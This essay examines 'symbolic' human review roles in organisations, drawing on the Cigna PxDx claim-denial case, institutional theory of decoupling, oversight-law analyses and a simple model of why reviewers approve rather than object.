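# Symbolic human oversight in organisations: review roles that satisfy governance expectations without the power to intervene

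## What makes a review role symbolic

Organisations often appoint a person to check decisions that software, or another member of staff, has prepared. A bank has an officer look over the loan applications that its scoring system turns down; a benefits agency has caseworkers confirm what its computer has calculated. Sometimes the organisation wants to catch errors, and sometimes it appoints a reviewer because a law requires a human check or a customer or board expects one. A *review role* is a job or duty to examine a decision or output, before or after it takes effect, and to approve, change or stop it. A *symbolic review role* shows outsiders that a human check exists, but its holder cannot change outcomes, or in practice does not. This can happen even with simple software, and one well-documented case involved little more than a list.

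### The Cigna case

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a treatment did not match the diagnosis, software sent the claim for denial to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Many American states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. Former employees said the directors signed the denials electronically, in batches, without opening the patients' files. Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

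That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that fifty claims took ten seconds, which is a fifth of a second each. According to an internal spreadsheet, a single director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that director did nothing else for seven hours a day over forty working days, each claim got only about eight seconds.

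Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, explained that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them, because an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made denial cheap by working without either step. "The PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse," he said.

Cigna disputes the account and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews come after treatment and so deny nobody care. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) called the article misleading and argued that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. In its answer to the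 complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the paragraph containing the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures, but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled between those two filings, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The patients alleged that their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna replied that this had happened, since doctors used PxDx. The court disagreed and said that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. It also remarked,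 when discussing a California statute that allows only licensed professionals to make such denials, that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even provide oversight of the algorithm.

None of this is a finding of fact, because no court has yet tried the case. The 1.2-second figure came from the patients' complaint, which drew on ProPublica's article, so the ruling does not independently confirm it. The court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, lost their remaining claims because they could not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on them. According to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the other three went forward with a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and two of them also with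 a claim under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the two sides were proposing a timetable of filings that ran to May 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

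### What a reviewer needs in order to intervene

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has stated the contrast that the California court was trying to draw. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, and distinguishes it from a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". This is design guidance rather than a legal test, and courts and regulators apply their own tests. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control although the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment.

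*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reduces that capacity to two requirements. The overseer must understand enough to recognise when action is needed, and must have enough control, or causal influence, to carry it out. Understanding requires time, competence, and information from outside the system under review. Influence requires authority and protection for the person who uses it. Kasneci and Kasneci name much the same five conditions. The Cigna case helps show why each one matters, because we can imagine the other four restored and see what kind of review remains.

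Time is the easiest to measure. A hypothetical reviewer with 400 cases to clear in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, with no breaks and no time allowed for opening the file or recording a reason. Whether 63 seconds is enough depends on the question. The EDPS compares confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the photograph shows a driving offence, which takes longer. If a proper look at a difficult case takes ten minutes, the reviewer could examine 42 cases properly in a day and would have to ignore the other 358. If she gives ten minutes to only 20 of them, the remaining 380 get about 35 seconds each. Every careful review leaves less time for the rest, and a reviewer who knows this will hesitate to start one. At Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per case, she would clear 21,000 cases in the same working day. A medical director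 working at that speed would not open the file, even with access to all of it, full authority and a sympathetic boss.

Even with ten minutes for each claim, a director who sees only the diagnosis code, the procedure code and the software's verdict can do little except repeat the software's comparison and reach the same answer. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims reached them without even basic details such as the patient's race and gender. The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician, shows what the missing record could contain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show a previously documented deficiency, although the test had been ordered to check for a deficiency. An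 outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This one reversal does not show how many other denials were wrong, but the facts that decided it were in a file that, by the former employees' account, nobody signing PxDx denials had opened. Access to the file does not guarantee a correct decision either, since the doctor who handled the appeal cited the records and still got it wrong, at least in the outside reviewer's judgment.

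The directors in the Cigna process were doctors, so they had the competence to review its decisions. A clerk with the file and ten minutes could have confirmed that the codes did not match, but could not have said whether the patient's doctor had a good reason for the test. How much competence a role demands depends on what the reviewer may do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that many common designs ask the human to correct the machine's output, which requires someone as capable as the machine at the original task. A reviewer who may only abort the task needs only to recognise an error, which can be much easier.

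Authority means the power to stop or change the outcome. Cigna argued in court that its directors could either approve or deny the claims before them. If the payment system had issued the denial whatever a director clicked, time, records and medical training would not have enabled the director to change the outcome. Something close to this happened in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

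A reviewer with the authority to object also needs protection from being penalised for using it, and organisation charts do not show whether that protection exists. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that anyone was penalised for a low figure, so the evidence is circumstantial, but a director who insisted on opening every file would soon have ranked at the bottom. The EDPS describes a clearer case in Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, which ran from 2016 to 2019. By its account, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system's debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

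In each of these variations, one missing condition is enough to make the role symbolic, even when the other four are present. Cigna's directors reportedly lacked both time and records, so they could not use their competence, which was real, or the authority Cigna says they had.

Having all five does not guarantee that a reviewer will object. The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024), the last of which is that the reviewer has "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing the risks that the role exists to reduce. A reviewer can have an hour for each case, the full file, a secure job and the power to say no, and still not care. Kasneci and Kasneci's phrase would not cover this reviewer, who has the capacity. The EDPS's definition would, because it depends on whether the involvement improves decisions. For the same reason, a review role is also symbolic if its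 holder could change outcomes but in practice does not.

### Built for show, failing in earnest, or seldom needed

A reviewer may almost never object for any of three reasons. The organisation may have created the role for show, wanting only a signature. It may have intended the role to work but seen it fail. Or the role may work, and the proposals that reach the reviewer may rarely warrant an objection.

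Review roles commonly fail without being symbolic, though people often assume that a role that fails must have been a sham. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even though they were qualified and had the images in front of them. The cause was *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. A role can also be genuine even if the reviewer rarely objects. An engineer who checks a careful colleague's load calculations may approve two hundred in a row and then find an error in the next.

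In its motion to dismiss, Cigna relied on Muney's explanation that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny. Even if the list was excellent and nearly every denial was correct, that would not show that the doctors' review had any effect, because on the reported account they would have signed a wrong denial as readily as a right one. A system's accuracy and its reviewer's effect are separate quantities, so an organisation cannot use the first as evidence of the second.

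An organisation's intent could in principle settle whether a review role is symbolic, but intent is hard to prove. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", so they sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who said it was fine. People looking for cover would do this, but so would conscientious people. In 2014, when Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list, officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, and they acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience". This is good evidence that Cigna wanted to save money, but it doesn't show that anybody wanted the doctor's review to be hollow. They may never have thought about it. Motives also differ between the executive who approves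 a role, the lawyer who words it and the manager who sets the workload, and a role that was sincerely intended can become symbolic as the number of cases grows.

A more useful test is whether outcomes would differ without the reviewer, regardless of intent. Going by the former employees' account, it is hard to see which patients would have received a different letter if Cigna had replaced its medical directors with a program that signed every flagged denial.

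The test has to cover cases that might arise as well as those that did, or it would class a role as symbolic merely because nothing had yet gone wrong. It also has to count indirect effects, because colleagues who expect someone to read their work may prepare it better, and outcomes can then depend on a reviewer who overrides nothing. Gaube and colleagues point to evidence that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases, so a reviewer may pass the test by making outcomes worse, in which case the role is perhaps harmful but not symbolic. The EDPS's "meaningful" is a stricter standard, since it requires decisions to get better.

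Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to define part of this idea precisely. They model the software as a machine that pauses at certain points to query a human. A query is "real" only if the process can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible final outputs, so that the human's answer can affect which outputs are possible. If the software makes no real queries and the person can only let it run or halt it, they call this "trivial monitoring". Their example is a navigation program that offers one route, which the driver can accept or refuse. If the program offers several routes and lets the driver choose, the query is real. They do not count halting as a different output, although they accept that the power to halt can be crucial for safety.

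This definition covers only what the design permits, not whether the reviewer has enough information to decide. Suppose a Cigna director's refusal to sign would have led to payment of the claim. The query would then have been real in the formal sense, but a doctor with 1.2 seconds and no file still had no grounds for answering either way. Even the formal property is hard to establish from outside. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to make sure the machine does not ignore or invert the human's answers.

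### Approval rate, override and catch rate

In practice people judge review roles by numbers, and it matters which ones. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system or colleague proposed. The *approval rate* is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer lets through. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops:

- approval rate = cases let through ÷ cases reviewed
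- catch rate = wrong outputs stopped ÷ wrong outputs that reached the reviewer

The terms "approve" and "override" are awkward when the system proposes a refusal. At Cigna, the software proposed denying payment, so a director who signed the denial was approving the proposal, and one who insisted on paying the claim would have been overriding it. ProPublica's figures include denials but not any flagged claims that directors declined to deny, so nobody outside the company can calculate the approval or override rate from them.

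The catch rate is a much better guide than the approval rate to whether outcomes would differ without the reviewer. Removing a reviewer who catches no errors would change nothing, except that people may prepare work more carefully when they expect it to be reviewed. But the catch rate is harder to obtain. Any organisation that logs its reviews can quickly calculate an approval rate, whereas a catch rate requires someone to know, independently of the reviewer, which outputs were wrong. Organisations therefore tend to use the approval rate instead, though it is a poor substitute. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when most outputs go through unchanged, the reason may be a strong model or a ceremonial review. An idle reviewer of a bad system and a vigilant reviewer of a very good one can both approve 99 cases in 100.

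## Why organisations create review roles that change nothing

An organisation may have good reasons to employ a reviewer even if it cannot tell whether the reviewer catches any errors. Imagine a lender whose software scores loan applications and refuses 400 a day with no human involved. A newspaper reports that the software turned down a nurse because of a clerical error. Customers complain, the bank that funds the lender asks who checks the refusals, and the lender's lawyers point to a data-protection rule on automated decisions. In response, the lender appoints a loan reviewer a few months later.

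Nobody in this story wanted a sham, but the customers, the bank and the lawyers all asked for a human reviewer without asking how many wrong refusals that reviewer should stop.

### From an outside demand to a job description

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard sociological account of such appointments. It argues that an organisation also adopts a structure because the people it depends on regard that structure as proper. Having it makes the organisation legitimate in their eyes, and legitimacy brings money, support and freedom from awkward questions. Most theories at the time held that organisations set up offices, departments and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently, but researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and left their own decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs that make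 a structure seem proper "myths". A myth in this sense may be true, but people take it for granted without checking whether the structure works in the case at hand.

One of their examples is the No Smoking sign. A building's owner needs the signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them. Another is the econometric forecast that perhaps nobody in the firm reads or believes. It reassures investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can use it to show that they acted prudently. A loan reviewer can serve both purposes. The lender can answer its funding bank's question now, and after a scandal it can produce a human signature for every refusal. The lender gets these benefits as soon as it appoints the reviewer, even before she has reviewed any files.

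Legal pressure can lead organisations to create review roles that no law requires. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied the personnel practices of 52 American organisations during and after the civil rights movement. The laws and orders of the 1960s prohibited discrimination at work, but none required employers to let non-union staff appeal against a manager's decision. Formal grievance procedures for those staff still grew exponentially in number between 1964 and 1983. Edelman counted only written policies that allowed at least two higher levels of management to review a decision, and excluded "open door" policies that merely invited employees to talk. An organisation's size, its closeness to the public sector and whether it had a distinct personnel function helped to explain how readily it adopted a formal procedure.

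Edelman argues that an organisation facing a new law "must comply (or at least appear to comply)" to keep its legitimacy, but also wants the law to disrupt its work as little as possible. A grievance procedure served both aims. Non-union procedures were less likely than union-negotiated ones to let the employee bring counsel or take a final appeal to an impartial outsider, so the employer usually made the final decision. Edelman concedes that the search for legitimacy would be very hard to separate from the wish for efficiency or for control over workers. An employer that only wanted fewer disputes might have written the same policy.

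Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, put more emphasis on the vagueness of the law. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, explains that the Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining discrimination, so organisations had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. They built what Edelman calls *symbolic structures*, which are offices, policies or procedures that signal attention to law. The term is broader than "symbolic review role" because it also covers structures that work well.

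The lender faces the same vagueness. Suppose the rule its lawyers found calls for "meaningful" human involvement without specifying how many minutes a review should take, what the reviewer must read or what happens when she objects. The lender asks its compliance officer to fill in these details. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that broad and ambiguous law gives managers a critical role in deciding what it means from day to day, and that the result is often a largely symbolic policy. She also argues that courts then come to accept such policies as signs of fair practice.

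A compliance officer in this position seldom designs oversight from scratch. Meyer and Rowan describe the parts of formal organisation as building blocks that are already available in society and take little effort to assemble. "Loan reviewer, reporting to the head of operations" is one such block, which the board, the bank and the regulator will all recognise. She could instead propose that the lender investigate a random sample of refusals each month and publish how many were wrong. That might protect applicants better, but she would have to explain it to everyone, and it would create a public record of the lender's mistakes.

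Other lenders then copy the role. Employers responded to civil rights law in many ways, and according to Talking About Organizations' account of Edelman's findings, some responses gained acceptance because they showed effort, and then became established in other organisations. Nobody had to show that these practices reduced discrimination. Meyer and Rowan add that an organisation becomes easier to accuse of negligence if it omits an accepted structure or devises an unusual one. Once a dozen lenders have loan reviewers, the thirteenth has to justify not having one, even if none of the twelve has measured how many errors its reviewer catches.

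The compliance officer writes the job description last, with a future inspection in mind. It requires the reviewer to sign off every automated refusal within one working day, record the date and time, and submit a complete log each month. These duties produce evidence that a review took place, but the job description neither allows her time to open a file nor specifies what happens if she disagrees.

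The lender applies the same logic to staffing. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 refusals would require nearly ten full-time reviewers. The lender hires one, who has 63 seconds per case, like the hypothetical reviewer described earlier. One reviewer is enough to satisfy the bank and the lawyers, because either arrangement puts a name on every refusal and the two look alike from outside. Paying nine more salaries would only improve the decisions, and no outsider has asked to see that improvement.

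### Stopping at the visible requirement

An economic model can produce this result without drawing on sociology. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to a business. The vendor chooses how open the system will be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm, which the paper calls mitigation. The customer buys only if openness reaches a fixed minimum. More openness costs money and makes the vendor's failures easier to prove, so the vendor provides exactly the minimum.

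Mitigation works differently, because no minimum applies to it. In the model, the probability of harm is θ − *e*, where θ is the initial risk and *e* is the amount of mitigation. Mitigation costs *ke*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. If λ*F* is the scale of the penalty for proven harm, the vendor keeps adding mitigation until the next unit would cost more than it saves in expected penalties:

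*e* = (λ*F* ÷ *k*) × exposure

"Exposure" here measures how strongly the vendor expects evidence of harm to lead to enforcement, after accounting for how the customer's monitoring responds to the vendor's choices. A vendor with low exposure does little mitigation, even if it fully meets the visible requirement. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the initial risk is 0.6, and removing all of it would be best for society. A vendor whose customer would find it expensive to switch, and who faces no independent audit, reduces the risk by only 0.23, leaving a 0.37 probability of harm. They call this outcome "proxy compliance". The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on real firms.

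Burnat and Davidson do not model review roles, but the lender's choice has the same structure. Anyone can check whether it employs a reviewer, but few can tell whether she has the time, records and authority to do the job. The comparison is limited because a wrongly refused applicant is often a good customer lost, which gives the lender its own reason to catch errors even if no regulator ever looks. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim, by contrast, keeps the money. On this reasoning, symbolic review should be most common where the organisation gains from the errors, or at least loses nothing from them.

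### Two kinds of decoupling

The reviewer's job description now requires more than her working day allows. Meyer and Rowan call this kind of gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does *decoupling*. Decoupling solves a practical problem for the lender. The head of operations wants refusals sent the same day, and ten-minute reviews by one person would create a backlog within hours. The lender could reject the demand for a human check, but it would lose the bank's support. It could admit that the role does not fit the work, or promise to make it effective next year, but either statement would concede that today's reviews are inadequate. The lender avoids these problems by keeping the reviewer and still sending refusals the same day.

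The gap lasts because few people look into it. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations like this minimise inspection because it can uncover embarrassing facts, and they make what remains ceremonial. The reviewer's manager checks that the monthly log is complete but does not reopen any of the cases. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies also often accept credentials and categories at face value. The bank's annual questionnaire asks whether a human reviews refusals, and the lender truthfully answers yes. A more searching question might create a problem for the bank too.

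An auditor who sat beside the reviewer for an hour would see a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), argue that research on decoupling has concentrated on this gap and overlooked a more common and consequential one between means and ends. An organisation with a means–ends gap does what its policy says, but the activity does not achieve its intended goal.

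Suppose the lender, embarrassed by the auditor's visit, hires the other nine reviewers. Each of them now spends ten minutes on every refusal and fills in a thirty-point checklist on whether the form is complete, the identity documents are valid and the software calculated the score correctly. But most of the wrong refusals come from out-of-date credit records, which the checklist does not cover. Practice now matches policy, and the reviewers are busy and sincere, but nearly all the wrong refusals still go out. On the former employees' account, the Cigna process was a policy–practice gap. If the doctors had opened every file but used it only to confirm that the codes did not match, it would have been a means–ends gap.

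Bromley and Powell link the second kind to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to align practice with policy even where nobody can tell whether the practice works. They expect internal structures to become more complex, reform to become constant and resources to be diverted from core goals. At the lender, this would mean appointing a quality manager to audit the checklists, revising the checklist every year, and taking experienced underwriters off lending to fill it in. More scrutiny of the wrong thing can therefore make a review role larger and more expensive while leaving it just as symbolic.

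Interviews suggest that staff at technology companies recognise the problem. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had done so within the previous three years. Many of the interviewees' efforts to make ethics work routine through release procedures, documentation and reusable software tools had succeeded. But the researchers found "significant decoupling" between these practices and changes in the direction of products. The ethics staff lacked authority over products, depended on the support of senior leaders, and had goals that conflicted with the product teams' features and deadlines.

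The interviews are evidence of how people in these jobs experience the work, but they cannot establish what the products would have looked like without those people. Many of the jobs also involve research or tool-building. Even so, the pattern is close to a means–ends gap, in which people follow the procedures but the product ships much as it would have otherwise.

### How rules reward adding a person

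The lender's lawyers started from a rule, and the wording of such rules can make it attractive to appoint a reviewer in name only. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk-assessment tool, used in criminal justice and child welfare. Green grouped the documents by their central principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following academic and news coverage, so the counts describe only his collection. Many of the documents also apply to private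 firms.

As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender whose software refuses applicants by itself must qualify for an exception and provide safeguards, which can include a human who will reconsider the case on request. If a reviewer signs each refusal before it is issued, the decision is no longer solely automated on a literal reading, and the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

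Green concludes that provisions like this may create an incentive to add superficial oversight to get round the rule, but does not count the organisations that have done so. The applicant can even end up worse off than with no reviewer. Under full automation, she could have asked for a person to look at her case, but once someone has spent 63 seconds on it, the lender may say that a person already has. European regulators reject the literal reading of the article.

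Similar rules outside the EU create the same incentive. Green found GDPR-style default prohibitions on solely automated decisions in Argentina, Mauritius, Kenya and South Africa. Laws or bills in Brazil, Bahrain, Uganda, Québec and the United States allow such decisions but require protections for the people affected. An organisation can avoid either the prohibition or the required protections by putting a person in the process.

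New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making, so a human signature alone should not exempt a tool. But an employer can still say that its recruiters exercise their own judgement and that the software's help is not substantial, and the employer is the first to decide whether the law covers its tool.

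Documents that emphasise discretion are even easier to comply with, because an organisation can satisfy them by stating that its staff are free to disagree. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Green reports that the county's human services department said the tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when the public grew concerned, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that required human review. The lender could tell investors that its software outperforms human underwriters and tell applicants that a human makes the decision. Both statements could be accurate, but together they imply that the lender relies on less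 accurate underwriters to check more accurate software.

All seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement rule out a rubber stamp, but none defines the term precisely. The lender must therefore interpret the standard for itself, as American employers had to in the 1960s. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto find that more recent EU laws give the human very different tasks. Under the AI Act, an overseer's job is to monitor a system, interpret what it does, detect problems and decide when to stop it, which they think presumes almost superhuman abilities. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve qualified staff in handling complaints about content moderation, which implies that everything before the complaint may be automated. Schwemer and Koivisto question whether adding a human in these ways corrects errors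 or merely lends the process legitimacy.

Green argues that human oversight policies have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He cites studies of automation bias and evidence that people who override an algorithm typically make the decision worse. Second, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials and the public feel safe once a human is involved. The policies also shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

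Much of the second flaw depends on the first, because the public's sense of security would be justified if reviewers reliably caught errors. Green cites one evaluation in which staff using the Allegheny tool overrode many of its errors, so the inability he describes is a strong tendency with exceptions, and a policy might do good in one agency and only shield another from criticism. His point about responsibility is more robust, since a leader can blame a competent reviewer as easily as an incompetent one. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it.

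Lawmakers keep requiring human oversight, and organisations rarely object, despite the weak evidence for it. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) starts from this puzzle. The usual justifications are that a human improves the system's performance, preserves human agency or makes clear who is responsible, but he considers the value of each hard to demonstrate. He also objects to treating oversight as a single thing, because in his analysis the law requires a human in three different capacities: as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as an input to a supply chain. Each creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation, with different consequences for who is accountable.

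According to Goldenfein, managers can use all these forms to coordinate competing aims, including regulatory compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. On paper, the loan reviewer makes the final decision. Her signature satisfies the legal rule without slowing the software, and some of the responsibility for a refusal can fall on a named employee rather than the lender. These benefits help explain why organisations keep paying for review roles that change nothing for applicants.

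### When a role made for show becomes real

Organisations that create these roles are usually less cynical than this may suggest. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence people place in ceremonial structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that staff who commit to the façade also commit to making things work behind it. The lender's compliance officer may sincerely believe that a reviewer will catch errors. When a law is vague, honest people also have to guess what it requires, and creating a recognised role is a sensible first guess.

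The theory also explains a little too much, because one can say that the lender created a review role for efficiency if it works and for legitimacy if it fails. *Institutionalized Organizations* proposes tests of its claims but does not report any. Edelman's data show that legal pressure spread a review procedure, but not whether the procedure helped anyone. Even a procedure that leaves the employer with the last word gives employees written steps to follow and a deadline for an answer, which they did not have under an arbitrary foreman.

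Sociologists call it *recoupling* when an organisation starts to practise what it had only professed. In a 2010 study, András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting method on paper while its veteran officials kept allocating money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire staff who understood the method. These newcomers believed in it, and they began to apply it in earnest as they gained influence in the agency.

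The loan reviewer could do something similar. Suppose she lists refusals that look wrong and finds thirty that rest on the same out-of-date credit file. She takes the list to the head of operations, along with the lender's policy, which says that she examines every refusal, and points out that nobody can do so in 63 seconds. He cannot easily disown the policy, because the bank has a copy. The lender wrote the policy for outsiders, but it gives her an argument inside the firm that she would not have had if the lender had never claimed to review anything.

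In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff made progress by presenting their concerns as matters of regulatory compliance or product quality, which product teams already had reason to care about. Concerns that fitted neither description were hard to advance. The title refers to the narrow version of the ethics work that survived. A reviewer at a lender would probably meet the same limit. She might get a credit file corrected, because the lender can treat the problem as a data error, but get nowhere with a complaint that its lending criteria are unfair.

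Recoupling also disrupts work for the people around the reviewer. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school where accountability had been largely a formality until a new principal began enforcing it in the classrooms. In his 2010 account, teachers who were used to working with little interference called the result "turmoil". At the lender, a reviewer who begins to open files will delay refusals that used to go out the same day, and she will question the work of colleagues who had come to rely on her signature.

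## Why disagreeing costs a reviewer more than approving

Suppose the loan reviewer suspects that the software has refused a good applicant. Signing the refusal takes a few seconds, and she will probably never hear of the case again. Sending it back means writing a note, finding a colleague to reopen the application and explaining the delay to the head of operations. She may also be wrong. A small decision model can illustrate when the extra work and the risk of being wrong outweigh her suspicion. Its numbers are hypothetical, and real reviewers do not do this calculation in their heads.

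### A model of one decision

Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own estimate, that the output in front of her is wrong. Her choice also depends on five other quantities:

- *c* is the extra effort and friction of objecting instead of approving.
- *F* is the penalty she expects if her objection proves mistaken.
- *L* is her loss if someone traces a wrong approval to her.
- *d* is the probability that someone does.
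- *r* is the credit she earns for a correct objection.

If she approves, she expects to lose *pdL*. If she objects, she pays *c* in any case, pays *F* if the output was right after all, and earns *r* if it was wrong. Her expected loss from objecting is therefore *c* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *pr*. Objecting is the better choice for her when this is smaller than *pdL*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*c* + *F*) ÷ (*dL* + *r* + *F*)

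In this example, objecting causes her 2 units of trouble, a mistaken objection adds 5 more, and a wrong approval brings 50 if it is traced to her. Nobody rewards correct objections, so *r* is 0. If only 2 per cent of wrong approvals are traced to her, as may happen where few people recheck cases, the threshold is 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. No probability can exceed 1, so she signs even when she is certain the refusal is wrong, because objecting would bring her 2 units of trouble and approving would bring an average of 50 × 0.02, or 1.

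If 20 per cent of wrong approvals come back to her, her threshold for objecting falls to a 47 per cent chance of error (7 ÷ 15). If all of them came back, it would fall to 13 per cent.

The threshold reaches 1 whenever *c* is at least *dL* + *r*, and beyond that point she never objects. *F* does not appear in this condition because a reviewer who is certain does not expect to be mistaken, so only effort and friction can stop her. *F* still matters a great deal to a reviewer who has doubts. With *d* at 0.2, raising *F* from 5 to 50 lifts the threshold from 0.47 to 0.87, so fear of being wrong can suppress nearly every objection that rests on a suspicion.

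Most reviewers are seldom sure. If one refusal in twenty is wrong, the loan reviewer starts each file with *p* at 0.05. To raise that to 0.47, she has 63 seconds to find evidence that is about 17 times as likely to appear in a wrong refusal as in a right one. The model takes her estimate as given, so it can explain why a reviewer with doubts keeps quiet, but not why a hurried or overly trusting reviewer has no doubts.

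### The effort of saying no

The design of a software form can increase *c*. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend cases for immigration action, and officials accept or reject each recommendation. Officials must give a reason only when they reject one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on training materials that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests.

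At the loan reviewer's pace, a three-minute note explaining a disagreement takes as long as reviewing nearly three other cases. The note also puts her judgement on record under her name, where a manager can question it, whereas an official who accepts a recommendation leaves no reasoning to criticise.

Privacy International also found that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance, and reads both features as pressure to accept. The longer window gives managers more time to pressure an official to reverse a rejection, but it also lets the official undo a mistaken one, which should make rejecting less frightening.

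The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, records the Home Office's account of IPIC. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official must still enter it in the main casework systems. The ICO accepted this explanation, though it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. Privacy International has since made a wider complaint to the ICO, *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

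The reply is partly persuasive. In the model, *c* is the difference in effort between objecting and approving, and an official who accepts also has to type something. If the two tasks take equally long, the explanation adds little to *c* beyond the discomfort of justifying oneself. The absence of targets also removes one obvious source of *F*. The two sides disagree about the stakes too. Privacy International says that the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations, whereas the Home Office insists that IPIC only suggests which case an official should take up next. The requirement to explain is good evidence of an uneven interface, but measuring how many rejections it deters would require comparing rejection rates with and without it.

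### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

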